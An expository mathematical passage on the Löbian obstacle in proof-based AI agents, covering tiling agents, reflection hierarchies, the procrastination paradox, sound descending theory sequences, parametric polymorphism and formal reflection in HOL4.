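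PA+Π1 and ZFC each prove statements that the other does not. If ZFC is consistent, PA+Π1 proves Con(ZFC), which ZFC does not prove. An example in the other direction is Goodstein's theorem, which is provable in ZFC but not in PA+Π1. The "agent simulates predictor" variant of Newcomb's problem shows how this difference affects an agent that faces a predictor.

The construction relies on a lemma about sentences built from Π1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not". For any such sentence φ, ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ:

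- Suppose PA+Π1 proves φ. ZFC proves that the axioms of PA+Π1 are true, so φ is true.
- Suppose φ is true. Rewrite it as a list of alternatives, each of which joins Π1 sentences and negations of Π1 sentences by "and". One alternative is true. Its Π1 sentences are axioms of PA+Π1, and its negated Π1 sentences are true Σ1 sentences, which PA proves by calculation.

PA with its reflection schema could replace ZFC here. If PA+Π1 proves φ, then PA proves "if ψ is true, then φ" for some true Π1 sentence ψ. Arithmetic can define truth for Π1 sentences, so one instance of the schema covers every ψ and yields φ. The consistency statement alone would not be enough, because it does not provide this general step from provability to truth.

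In the first arrangement, the agent searches for proofs in ZFC and the predictor uses PA+Π1. The predictor fills the second box if PA+Π1 proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent's choice depends on finitely many questions about what ZFC proves, so the lemma covers the sentence "the agent one-boxes". ZFC therefore proves that the predictor is right, and hence that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If ZFC is sound, the agent finds no proof of a better outcome, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

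In the second arrangement, the agent searches PA+Π1 and the predictor uses ZFC. Now the predictor's decision is a sentence of the kind the lemma covers, so PA+Π1 proves whether the second box is full. ZFC proves that the agent two-boxes in either case:

- If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, the best possible outcome.
- If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing.

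The predictor therefore leaves the second box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent loses the million because it can prove what is in the box before it chooses, and ZFC can prove how it will use that knowledge. In the first arrangement, the agent proves only that the prediction matches its choice.

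## 2013: an agent that trusts only weaker successors

Building another agent is also an action, but its effects depend on choices the new agent has yet to make. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The paper treats self-modification as a special case in which the successor replaces the agent that built it. The title compares such agents to floor tiles because each approves a successor of nearly the same design, which approves a similar one in turn. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work at two of the institute's workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

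### The model

Suppose a parent agent uses the base theory T and its successor uses S. They share a goal, and both act only on proofs. A successor that finds no proof does nothing, so an outcome counts as acceptable if it meets the goal or if nothing important changes.

Let Safe(b) mean "if the successor takes action b, the outcome is acceptable". The successor takes b only after it finds a proof of Safe(b) in S. The parent applies the same criterion to its own actions, so it builds the successor only if T proves that doing so leads to an acceptable outcome. The proof would go like this:

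1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then S proves Safe(b).
2. If the successor takes no action, nothing of importance changes.
3. For every action b, if S proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. For every action b, if the successor takes b, the outcome is acceptable, by lines 1 and 3.
5. Building the successor leads to an acceptable outcome, by lines 2 and 4.

The parent can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading the successor's program to confirm that the motors move only after a proof checker for S has accepted a proof. The proof search can be as complicated as the designer likes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

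The parent therefore does not need to know which action the successor will choose. The paper makes this a requirement and calls it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If a parent could predict exactly what its successor would do, the successor would hardly be smarter than the parent. The proof above refers to the successor's actions only in statements that hold "for every action b".

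Line 3 is a claim about the axioms of S, so reading the program cannot establish it. It is the instance of S's reflection schema for the formula Safe(x), and T has to prove it.

### A ZF agent builds a PA agent

Suppose the parent uses ZF and the successor uses PA. In the delivery robot's world, the successor chooses among refuelling plans, each a program coded by a number b. The goal is never to have more than 3 parcels waiting. The world, the plans and the successor are all programs, so Safe(b) is a formula of arithmetic.

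ZF, like ZFC, proves that every theorem of PA is true, so if PA proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true. This one argument gives line 3 for all infinitely many plans, including those the parent has never considered. The parent can then complete the proof and build the successor. If the successor also had axioms about its sensors or motors, the parent would have to justify those separately.

The successor is weaker than its parent. For example, the parent can prove that the Goodstein machine keeps ringing its bell, but the successor cannot. The successor can approve an agent of its own that uses Q, because PA proves line 3 for Q. But the robot's goal requires induction, which Q lacks, so this third agent would find no proof and do nothing.

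### Why a ZF agent cannot approve a ZF agent

Now suppose both agents use ZF. Line 3 becomes "for every action b, if ZF proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". Let A be the sentence "for every action b, Safe(b)". If ZF proved line 3, it would also prove A:

1. ZF proves that if A is provable in ZF, then so is Safe(b) for every b, because each Safe(b) follows from A.
2. By line 3, ZF then proves that if A is provable, Safe(b) holds for every b, which is A itself.
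3. So ZF proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

The parent can therefore approve the successor this way only if it can already prove that every action available to the successor is safe. The successor would then not need to check proofs.

The parent cannot even rule out plainly harmful actions. Suppose ZF proves that if the successor takes action d, the outcome is unacceptable. The successor takes d only if ZF also proves Safe(d), in which case ZF proves that the successor does not take d. But if the successor did take d, ZF could prove that too by simulating the program, so ZF would be inconsistent. The parent can therefore prove that the successor takes d only if ZF is inconsistent. It cannot prove that the successor does not take d, because ZF does not prove Con(ZF).

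LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor's conclusions the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is strange because the parent would act on the successor's proof if it had found the proof itself.

A tempting repair is to relax the criterion, so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if the theory proves that it is acceptable. Write Acc(b) for this condition. The diagonal lemma provides a formula that fits the definition:

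Acc(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □Acc(b)

But the definition gives □Acc(b) → Acc(b), so by Löb's theorem the agent's theory proves Acc(b) for every action b, and an agent with this criterion would accept any action, however harmful.

A designer could instead add a rule that permits any successor with the same axioms and the same criterion of action. This would let the agent copy itself, but the agent would be following an exception rather than reasoning from its goal. The rule also doesn't cover successors with different axioms.

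### Levels of trust

A parent can approve a successor with a weaker theory, so a designer might start with a very strong theory and weaken it slightly at each step. PA+Rα denotes the theory reached by adding the full reflection schema to PA α times, as in Feferman's progression, with ordinal notations the designer knows to be genuine.

An agent at level α uses PA+Rα. It can approve a successor at any lower level β because its axioms include the reflection schema of PA+Rβ. Löb's theorem prevents it from approving a successor at its own level. It also cannot approve one at a higher level, because that successor's theory contains all the parent's axioms, so trusting it would mean trusting the parent's own theory.

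So each successor has a lower level than its parent. Any falling sequence of ordinals ends, as in Goodstein's proof, so every chain of such agents is finite:

- An agent at level 3 can have descendants at levels 2, 1 and 0.
- An agent at level ω must choose a finite level for its successor. It can choose 1,000 or 1,000,000, but this choice limits how many more generations can follow.
- An agent at level ω·2 can build one at level ω + 1,000. After 1,000 more generations the chain reaches level ω, where the agent can again choose any finite level.

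In practice, an agent at level ω could choose a number so large that its descendants would never run out of levels. The more serious problem is that every change to the agent makes it weaker. An agent that replaces itself with a version that has a faster proof search must also give up axioms, although the faster search has nothing to do with them. The agent also has to set the limit on future generations before it knows how many it will need.

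Some goals require less trust in the successor's theory. If the goal is that a program never deletes a file, Safe(b) is a Π1 sentence, and a parent that uses PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA. This works because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and a consistent theory containing Q has no false Π1 theorems.

PA+1 is not enough if the goal is that something eventually happens. If a PA agent found a proof that a program searching PA's proofs for a contradiction halts, it might rely on the program halting to achieve its goal. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that PA has no such proof. That amounts to proving Con(PA+1), which PA+1 cannot do. A parent that uses PA+R1 can rule it out.

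The table lists some of the successors that a parent can approve for any arithmetical goal. In each row, the parent cannot approve a successor that uses the parent's own theory.

| Parent's theory | Some permitted successors |
|---|---|
| PA | Any fixed finite list of PA's axioms |
| PA+R1 | PA |
| PA+Rω | PA+Rn for any finite n |
| ZFC | PA+Rω; second-order arithmetic; any fixed finite list of ZFC's axioms |
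| ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal | ZFC; ZFC + Con(ZFC) |
| ZFC with inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal | ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for any finite n |
| ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal | ZFC with inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal |

A finite list of axioms can cover any proof the parent has in mind, since every proof uses only finitely many axioms. For any finite list of its own axioms, ZFC proves that some stage V_α of the hierarchy of sets satisfies them all, and that the arithmetical theorems that follow from the list are therefore true. But the parent must fix the list before it knows which proofs the successor will need, and the successor must choose a weaker list for its own successor, so ZFC behaves rather like level ω.

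Moving from PA to ZFC, or from ZFC to a large-cardinal axiom, gives the first agent stronger successors to choose from and makes longer chains possible. But an agent using any of these theories still cannot approve a successor as strong as itself, because Löb's theorem applies to all of them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this loss of strength, but only by using theories with specially designed axioms.

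### Why the model uses first-order logic and PA

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect real agents to be theorem provers. Real agents are uncertain about their surroundings, and they rarely have a proof that an action will work.

Logic is still useful for isolating the problem of trust. In a deterministic world, a parent agent should trust a successor that has the same axioms and checks proofs in the same way at least as much as it trusts itself. If it can't, the cause isn't noise or missing evidence. First-order logic also defines proof exactly, so the parent can describe the successor's proof checker in its own theory.

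PA suits this purpose, as it does the decision problems, because it can refer to proofs by their codes and satisfies P1 to P3. PA's axioms also hold in a standard structure, the natural numbers, and one of the paper's methods for avoiding the loss of strength relies on this.

### Accepting each case but not the generalisation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff connect the obstacle with an older puzzle about the limits of a reasoner's beliefs. Nik Weaver raised that puzzle in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* as an objection to an analysis of predicativism, the view that one may form sets only by building them up from below. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had argued that, for each ordinal below the ordinal Γ0, a predicativist can prove that there is no endless descent from it, but cannot prove this for Γ0 itself. In one version of the analysis, the predicativist moves through a series of theories based on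 repeated reflection, and must prove that each theory's place in the series has a genuine ordinal notation before adopting it.

Weaver objected that if we can show that a reasoner would accept every statement in some set, the reasoner should be able to see this too and go beyond the set, for example by asserting that the set is consistent. Each of the predicativist's steps has essentially the same justification as the one before, so someone who understands induction should be able to accept all the steps at once, which would be enough to reach Γ0.

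Weaver considered several replies. One was that the reasoner might see that each statement has an acceptable proof and still be unable to accept them all. He found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs with this effect, and *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009) repeats the point.

An agent that uses PA is in exactly this position. It can prove that PA proves each case of Goodstein's theorem, but it cannot prove the theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better theory could avoid the problem, so that whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, showed that no consistent theory T can do this if a program can recognise its axioms and PA is interpretable in it. The argument, which he credits to Feferman, uses the formula A(n) that means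 "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T":

1. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves A(n).
2. If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable in T".
4. If T also proved "for every n, A(n)", it would prove Con(T), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

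Replacing PA with ZFC or adding large cardinals therefore changes which generalisations are missing, but some always are.

Weaver also describes cases in which a machine keeps control. Suppose a machine may act once it has verified A, and its assistant, which uses the same axioms, reports that it has proved A. The machine cannot infer A from the report, so it has to check the whole proof, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is too long to write down.

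The designer can eliminate both cases by letting the machine act on either a proof of A or a proof that A is provable. But this rule does not help a machine that needs "for every n, A(n)" and has proved only that each A(n) is provable, or one that has proved "A, or A is provable" without knowing which holds.

Weaver's solution is to add a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The predicate can apply to sentences that mention assertibility themselves. Its axioms include these:

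- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

Weaver's logic has no axiom "if A is assertible, then A", because such an axiom would imply that every justification is sound, including any that used the axiom itself. For a similar reason, the logic does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

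With an axiom stating that the main axioms are assertible, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver lets the machine take an action if it proves that a sentence licensing the action is assertible. If the machine proves that A(n) is provable for every n, it can infer that each A(n) is assertible, and then that the generalisation "for all n, A(n)" is assertible. It can therefore act on the generalisation without having proved it.

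This makes the soundness of the original theory essential. Weaver shows that if the theory is sound, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But if the original theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the machine may take any action. Weaver expects a similar guarantee for ZFC, assuming inaccessible cardinals exist. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, adds a truth predicate to this approach and proves the resulting system consistent.

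The solution works for an assistant that only reports theorems, but not for a successor that acts. The parent can prove "if I build the successor, it is assertible that the goal will be met", but its criterion requires "if I build the successor, the goal will be met", which the axioms do not allow it to infer. Weaver suggests that a designer could avoid the difficulty by letting the successor think but not act, or, for a machine that modifies itself, by restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite.

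## 2013 to 2025: sequences of theories that keep their strength

A chain of agents on the ladder of reflection levels ends because each successor has a lower ordinal than its parent. An endless chain needs a sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, each of which proves the reflection schema of the next. An agent using T_0 could then build a successor using T_1, which could build one using T_2, and so on without end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains such a sequence, devised by Herreshoff. Its theories are consistent, but each proves a false statement.

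### Why unconditional trust fails

The simplest attempt defines T_n as PA plus the reflection schema for T_(n+1), for every n. This definition is circular, since each theory is defined in terms of the next and the chain never ends. The diagonal lemma still provides such a sequence, because it can define the provability formulas of all the theories at once.

Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "at least one T_n is consistent". Each T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)), which is reflection for a contradiction, so each T_n proves D. PA can verify this for all n at once. Now reason in PA + D:

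1. Some T_n is consistent, by D.
2. This T_n contains PA and proves D, so it proves every theorem of PA + D.
3. PA + D is therefore consistent.

So PA + D proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that D is false. Since PA is sound, no T_n is consistent.

*Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, by Stiennon, presents a more general explanation found by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. If a rule defines each theory's extra axioms in terms of what all the theories prove, then any two sequences that PA can show to obey the rule have the same theorems. A sequence in which every theory proves every sentence obeys the simple rule above, because reflection turns a contradiction in T_(n+1) into one in T_n. That sequence is therefore the only solution. The proof of the general result uses Löb's theorem, which is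 also a special case of that result.

### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff's theories make the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) mean "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". T_n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x (if T_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x)).

PA can settle ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) always holds, so T_n proves the whole reflection schema of T_(n+1). A parent using T_0 checks that 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF, then approves a successor that uses T_1. The successor makes the same check for 1, and so on.

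The argument against the simple sequence relied on PA verifying, for all n at once, that T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)). With the condition added, PA can still verify this for each particular n, but the obvious proof for all n uses Con(ZF), which PA does not prove.

Jacob Hilton's proof that the theories are consistent starts inside ZF, with the assumption that ZF is inconsistent:

1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. PA can check that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of T_n hold trivially and T_n has the same theorems as PA.
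2. ψ(n − 1) is true, so T_(n−1) has the same theorems as PA+R1. In the same way, T_(n−2) matches PA+R2, and so on up to T_0, which matches PA+Rn.
3. ZF proves that PA+Rn is sound for every n, so T_0 is consistent.

ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent". If T_0 were inconsistent, ZF would prove that it is, because a derivation of a contradiction can be verified in ZF. ZF would then prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is too. The other theories are then consistent by induction, because T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)) and a consistent theory containing Q has no false Π1 theorems.

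ZF is used here because it is strong enough to prove every PA+Rn sound, and because PA can check ZF's consistency case by case but cannot prove it in general. Any other theory with these properties would also work.

Every theory in this sequence is at least as strong as PA+Rk for every finite k, so every agent in the chain has all the theorems of those theories, including Goodstein's theorem. T_(n+1) contains PA, and T_n proves the reflection schema of T_(n+1), so T_n contains PA+R1. The same is true of T_(n+1), so T_n also contains PA+R2, and so on. Each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before it, because T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)) and T_(n+1) does not.

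### The false theorem

Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Roughly, if ZF were consistent, all the conditions would hold, so trust would be unconditional again and the collapse would recur.

Let U_n be T_n with Con(ZF) as an added axiom. Con(ZF) implies ψ(n), so U_n proves the reflection schema of T_(n+1). U_n also proves that U_(n+1) is consistent. If U_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_(n+1) would prove that ZF is inconsistent, and by reflection ZF would be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(ZF). PA proves all this for every n at once, because the single sentence Con(ZF) implies every ψ(n). The earlier argument therefore shows that U_0, U_1 and so on are all inconsistent, so each T_n proves ¬Con(ZF).

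These theories therefore have the same defect as PA + ¬Con(PA). An agent using one of them might wait forever for a program that searches ZF for a contradiction.

Albert Visser had already constructed a sequence with full reflection in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give a version of his proof whose condition is that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. They point out that his theories have false Σ1 theorems too.

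### An agent that never presses the button

A cleverer condition cannot remove the problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates the problem with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, the agent either presses the button or leaves everything as it is. It reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have a proof that someone will press later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

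With a sequence of theories, the story becomes a theorem. Let agent i use T_i, and let it wait if T_i proves that some later agent presses. Otherwise it presses. The diagonal lemma provides a formula for this rule:

Press(i) ↔ T_i does not prove "∃j > i Press(j)"

If T_i proves the reflection schema of T_(i+1), it can reason as follows:

1. Either agent i + 1 presses, or T_(i+1) proves that an agent after i + 1 presses.
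2. In the second case, an agent after i + 1 really does press, by reflection.
3. So an agent after i presses.

T_i proves that a later agent presses the button, so agent i waits. The same holds for every i, so nobody ever presses it, and each theory has proved something false.

According to Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that if each theory in an infinite sequence extending PA proves the soundness of the next, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, the theorem "a later agent presses" can hold because the pressing agent's number is one of these extras.

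The argument assumes that a formula of arithmetic can define the sequence, since Press(i) has to refer to T_i. Any computable sequence meets this condition, including the one that arises when each agent in a computable world writes its successor's program. If the definition is more complicated, T_i may be unable to prove which theory comes next. The argument still works if one adds all true Πn sentences to every theory, for some fixed n large enough to settle such facts, because the enlarged theories are still sound and each still proves reflection for the next. So no arithmetically definable sequence of sound theories can have full reflection at every step.

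Without definability, the conclusion can fail. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) studies families of theories whose language has a symbol for what each theory proves. The theories are arranged in a partial order that a program can enumerate, and each one states that all the theories below it are true. For some orders that contain endless descents, every theory in the family is true. The proof is nonconstructive. If no such order existed, one could use arithmetical truth to define which orders have no endless descents, which is impossible. By the button argument, no formula of arithmetic can define an endless descent through Alexander's theories, so no program could supply the theories in such a descent to a chain of agents.

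Replacing provability with truth gives a similar result. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, an online discussion, considers a language with infinitely many truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that mention predicates further along the list. Adding the usual axioms for truth outright seems to bring back the inconsistent sequence of theories, so the proposal attaches Herreshoff's condition to them. The resulting theory is unsound because of Stephen Yablo's paradox, which involves an endless list of sentences, each of which means that all later sentences on the list are untrue. If one of them were true, the next would be untrue, but all the sentences after that would also be untrue, which would make the next one true. The theory therefore proves each sentence on the list false, but if they are all false, each of them is true.

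Ordinary theories avoid these errors by proving less. If every version of the button agent uses ZFC, the agent cannot complete step 2, because ZFC does not prove its own reflection schema. The agent finds no proof that waiting is safe and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the paradox is resolved in ZFC, and warn that a fix for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

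### A sound sequence for safety goals

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein's repair asks for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence in which T_n is PA with one additional axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(T_(n+1))

Here ψ(n) means that n does not code a contradiction in ZFC. PA can check ψ(n) for each n, so T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)). The consistency proof is Hilton's, with PA+n in place of PA+Rn. Unlike Herreshoff's theories, these are also sound, because the only axiom of T_n that is not in PA follows from Con(T_(n+1)), and T_(n+1) is consistent.

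For a Π1 goal, a parent only needs to trust that its successor's theory is consistent, because a consistent theory containing Q has no false Π1 theorems. T_n can prove both this fact and Con(T_(n+1)), so it proves that T_(n+1) has no false Π1 theorems. If the goal is that the delivery robot never has more than 3 parcels waiting, Safe(b) is a Π1 sentence as long as a finite check can settle whether the successor takes action b. A parent using T_n can then approve a successor using T_(n+1), which can approve one using T_(n+2), and so on indefinitely.

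The method also covers goals with discounted rewards. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent has a default action, and a second component may suggest an alternative. The agent takes the alternative only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the expected rewards, the discount weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions, this comparison is a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how an agent using T_n can accept the comparisons that a later version proves in T_(n+1). The button goal is not discounted, because its utility does not depend on when someone presses the button.

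Each T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) does, so the proof-theoretic ordinal never rises along the sequence. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so it is eventually constant. Fallenstein conjectured that the constant is ε0, the ordinal of PA. Each T_n is PA plus a true Π1 sentence, and adding such a sentence adds no provably total functions, so T_n can prove that a program halts on every input only if PA proves the same functions total. The agents therefore cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, although they know that their successors are consistent.

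A designer who wants a stronger agent can apply the same construction to a stronger base theory. With ZFC in place of PA, the condition would be that n does not code a contradiction in ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal, since that theory proves all the necessary consistency statements. The condition can also refer to something weaker than ZFC, and Fallenstein remarks that ψ(n) could mean "n does not code a contradiction in T_0". This is enough to show that every theory in the sequence is consistent, for anyone who accepts that PA+1, PA+2 and so on are all consistent.

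Logicians already knew of such sequences. Gaifman had asked whether a computable sequence of theories could have each theory prove the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit the answer to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. Such a sequence exists, even among sound extensions of PA, but PA cannot prove "for every n, T_n proves Con(T_(n+1))" about any sequence of consistent theories. So the gap between checking each case and proving the general claim, which Herreshoff's condition relies on, is unavoidable.

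### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes parametric polymorphism, a method that lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. One way to set it up is to add to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. Call the new theory K. For each formula φ it has the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (if K proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1)).

A proof of a statement about κ justifies only the same statement about κ − 1. This small weakening lets K avoid Löb's theorem.

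The axioms of K are true whatever number κ stands for, by induction on its value. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If they are true when κ is k, then everything K proves about κ is true of k. This is what the axioms require when κ is k + 1, so they are true in that case too.

The agent's criterion has to change as well. An agent takes an action only if K proves that the outcome will stay acceptable for κ steps. Suppose a parent wants to build a successor that acts one step later and uses the same theory and criterion. The parent can reason like this:

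1. The successor takes action b only if K proves that, after b, things stay acceptable for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, it follows that after b things stay acceptable for κ − 1 steps.
3. Together with the step before the successor acts, this makes κ steps.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

The parent approves the successor, which can then approve a copy of itself. Each agent proves only that the outcome is acceptable for κ steps. But the axioms of K are true for every value of κ, so the designer can conclude that the outcome is acceptable for any number of steps, and hence forever. The method therefore suits the same safety goals as the sound sequence.

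It also avoids the button paradox. Before waiting, the agent would have to prove in K that someone presses within κ steps. A theorem of K must be true for every value of κ, and when κ is 0 this one would mean that someone presses immediately. That is false if the agent is going to wait, so K has no such theorem and the agent presses.

The method sacrifices mathematical strength. K proves no sentence without κ that PA does not already prove, because any structure that satisfies PA also satisfies all the axioms of K if κ stands for 0. A designer can add the axiom κ ≥ n for some particular n, and K then has the arithmetical theorems of PA+Rn. But a parent with this axiom can't pass it on if the goal doesn't mention κ. A successor's proof from κ ≥ n tells the parent only what holds if κ − 1 ≥ n, and the parent does not know that κ is that large. It can trust only a successor with the axiom κ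 ≥ n − 1. Each generation therefore loses one level of the extra strength, as in the hierarchy of reflection levels, until only PA remains. A later version of the method uses large cardinals.

### How much trust an endless sequence can carry

Some forms of trust in a theory are stronger than consistency but weaker than full reflection. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. This is equivalent to having no false Σn theorems, because the negation of a false Σn sentence is a true Πn sentence. It is also equivalent to having no false Π(n+1) theorems, because a theory that proves a false sentence "for every x, σ(x)", where σ is a Σn formula, also proves a false instance of σ.

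Each form of trust allows a parent to approve successors for certain goals, as long as Safe(b) has the same logical form as the goal:

| What the parent proves about the successor's theory | Goals covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | At most 3 parcels are ever waiting |
| 1-consistency | Also Σ1 and Π2 | The depot is empty at some time, or infinitely often |
| 2-consistency | Also Σ2 and Π3 | From some time on, at most 3 parcels wait; the long-run average reward is at least 1/2 |
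| Full reflection | All arithmetical goals | |

*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) constructs an endless computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. So a designer can have an endless chain of agents even for goals that require something to happen eventually.

The button story shows a drawback of this. Suppose each agent has a deadline for its proof search, and PA can prove that every deadline is finite. A program can then determine whether a given agent presses, so "some later agent presses" is a Σ1 sentence. If an agent with a 1-consistent theory proves this sentence and waits, a later agent does press, which means that agent failed to find the proof in time. So for any such schedule of deadlines, the proofs of the next theory's 1-consistency eventually become too long, and an agent that reaches this point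 cannot justify its successor before its deadline.

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no infinite computably enumerable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* restates the theorem in terms of Σ2 sentences, which makes its link to the button agent clear. Without deadlines, "agent j presses" means that no proof of a certain sentence exists, so it is Π1, and "some later agent presses" is Σ2. The button argument uses reflection only for sentences of the second kind, so it shows that each theory in such a sequence would prove a false Σ2 sentence.

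Pakhomov and Walsh use Gödel's theorem instead. Let S be the claim that a sequence of this kind exists, beginning with a 2-consistent theory T_0. In a weak theory of arithmetic with S as an added axiom, one can argue:

1. From T_1 onwards, each theory proves the next 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, because it means that for every n there is a certain proof.
2. T_0 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this sentence.
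3. T_0 also proves that T_1 is 2-consistent, so T_0 is consistent with S, taking T_1 as the new starting point.

The weak theory with S would therefore prove its own consistency, so S is false. The proof doesn't rule out the sequences for 1-consistency because a theory that is only 1-consistent might contradict the Π2 sentence in step 1.

The theorem also implies that no theory in Herreshoff's or Visser's sequence is 2-consistent. Each theory proves full reflection for the next, which includes 2-consistency. Because 2-consistency is a Π3 statement, if one theory were 2-consistent, its theorem that the next is 2-consistent would be true. By the same argument, every later theory would also be 2-consistent, and the sequence from that point on would contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem.

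Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether more complicated sequences could escape, for instance sequences that one can compute with a halting oracle. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one specifies the sequence:

- A formula can define which sentences are axioms of which theory. In that case a Π1 formula is enough for an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each proving the next 2-consistent, and a halting oracle can decide the axioms.
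- A formula can instead select, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of T_n. If each theory has to prove that whatever program the formula selects next is 2-consistent, a Π2 formula can do this but no Σ2 formula can. This excludes every sequence of programs that one can compute with a halting oracle.

The same pattern continues for 3-consistency and beyond, with one more quantifier at each level. Łełyk and Walsh's positive results extend Visser's trick by replacing the condition that no small number codes a contradiction in ZF. The new condition on T_n is that a certain strong theory has no false Σm theorems with small codes and short proofs, where m is the level of consistency wanted. When m is 1, a program can check this by searching for examples. When m is 2, no program can, and T_n can no longer settle its own condition by calculation.

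These sequences are therefore of little use to an agent that has to write its successor's program, because it would need an oracle to determine which program comes next. For Σ2 and Π3 goals, such as a guarantee about long-run averages, a chain of ordinary programs with 2-consistent theories has to end.

Even an oracle does not help with some goals beyond arithmetic, such as having the depot empty at some time however many parcels arrive at each step. Such goals have the form "for every set of numbers", followed by an arithmetical formula. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if it has no false theorems of this form. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no endless sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA0, computable or not, in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. Every such extension therefore has an ordinal rank, and a parent can trust only successors of lower rank. Repeating this kind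 of reflection α times over ACA0 gives a theory of rank α with proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α. For theories that extend a somewhat stronger system than ACA0, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal.

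## 2015 to 2026: higher-order logic and large cardinals in proof assistants

Until 2015, work on agents that trust their successors consisted almost entirely of theorems on paper. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein thought that researchers who studied only the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar therefore implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which is much stronger than PA.

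### Why HOL

Building reflection in software requires a proof checker, a formal definition of the checker's logic, and a proof that the logic is sound. HOL already had all three. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had used HOL4 to define the syntax, rules and meaning of HOL, and to prove the rules sound. HOL also suits arguments about models, because it has variables for sets and functions, which PA lacks.

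In HOL every expression has a type. The basic types are bool, which contains the two truth values, and ind, an infinite type used to define the numbers. For any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. A set of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values, a set of sets of numbers is a function from sets of numbers to truth values, and so on. HOL is also polymorphic, so a theorem can contain a type variable and then holds for every type put in its place.

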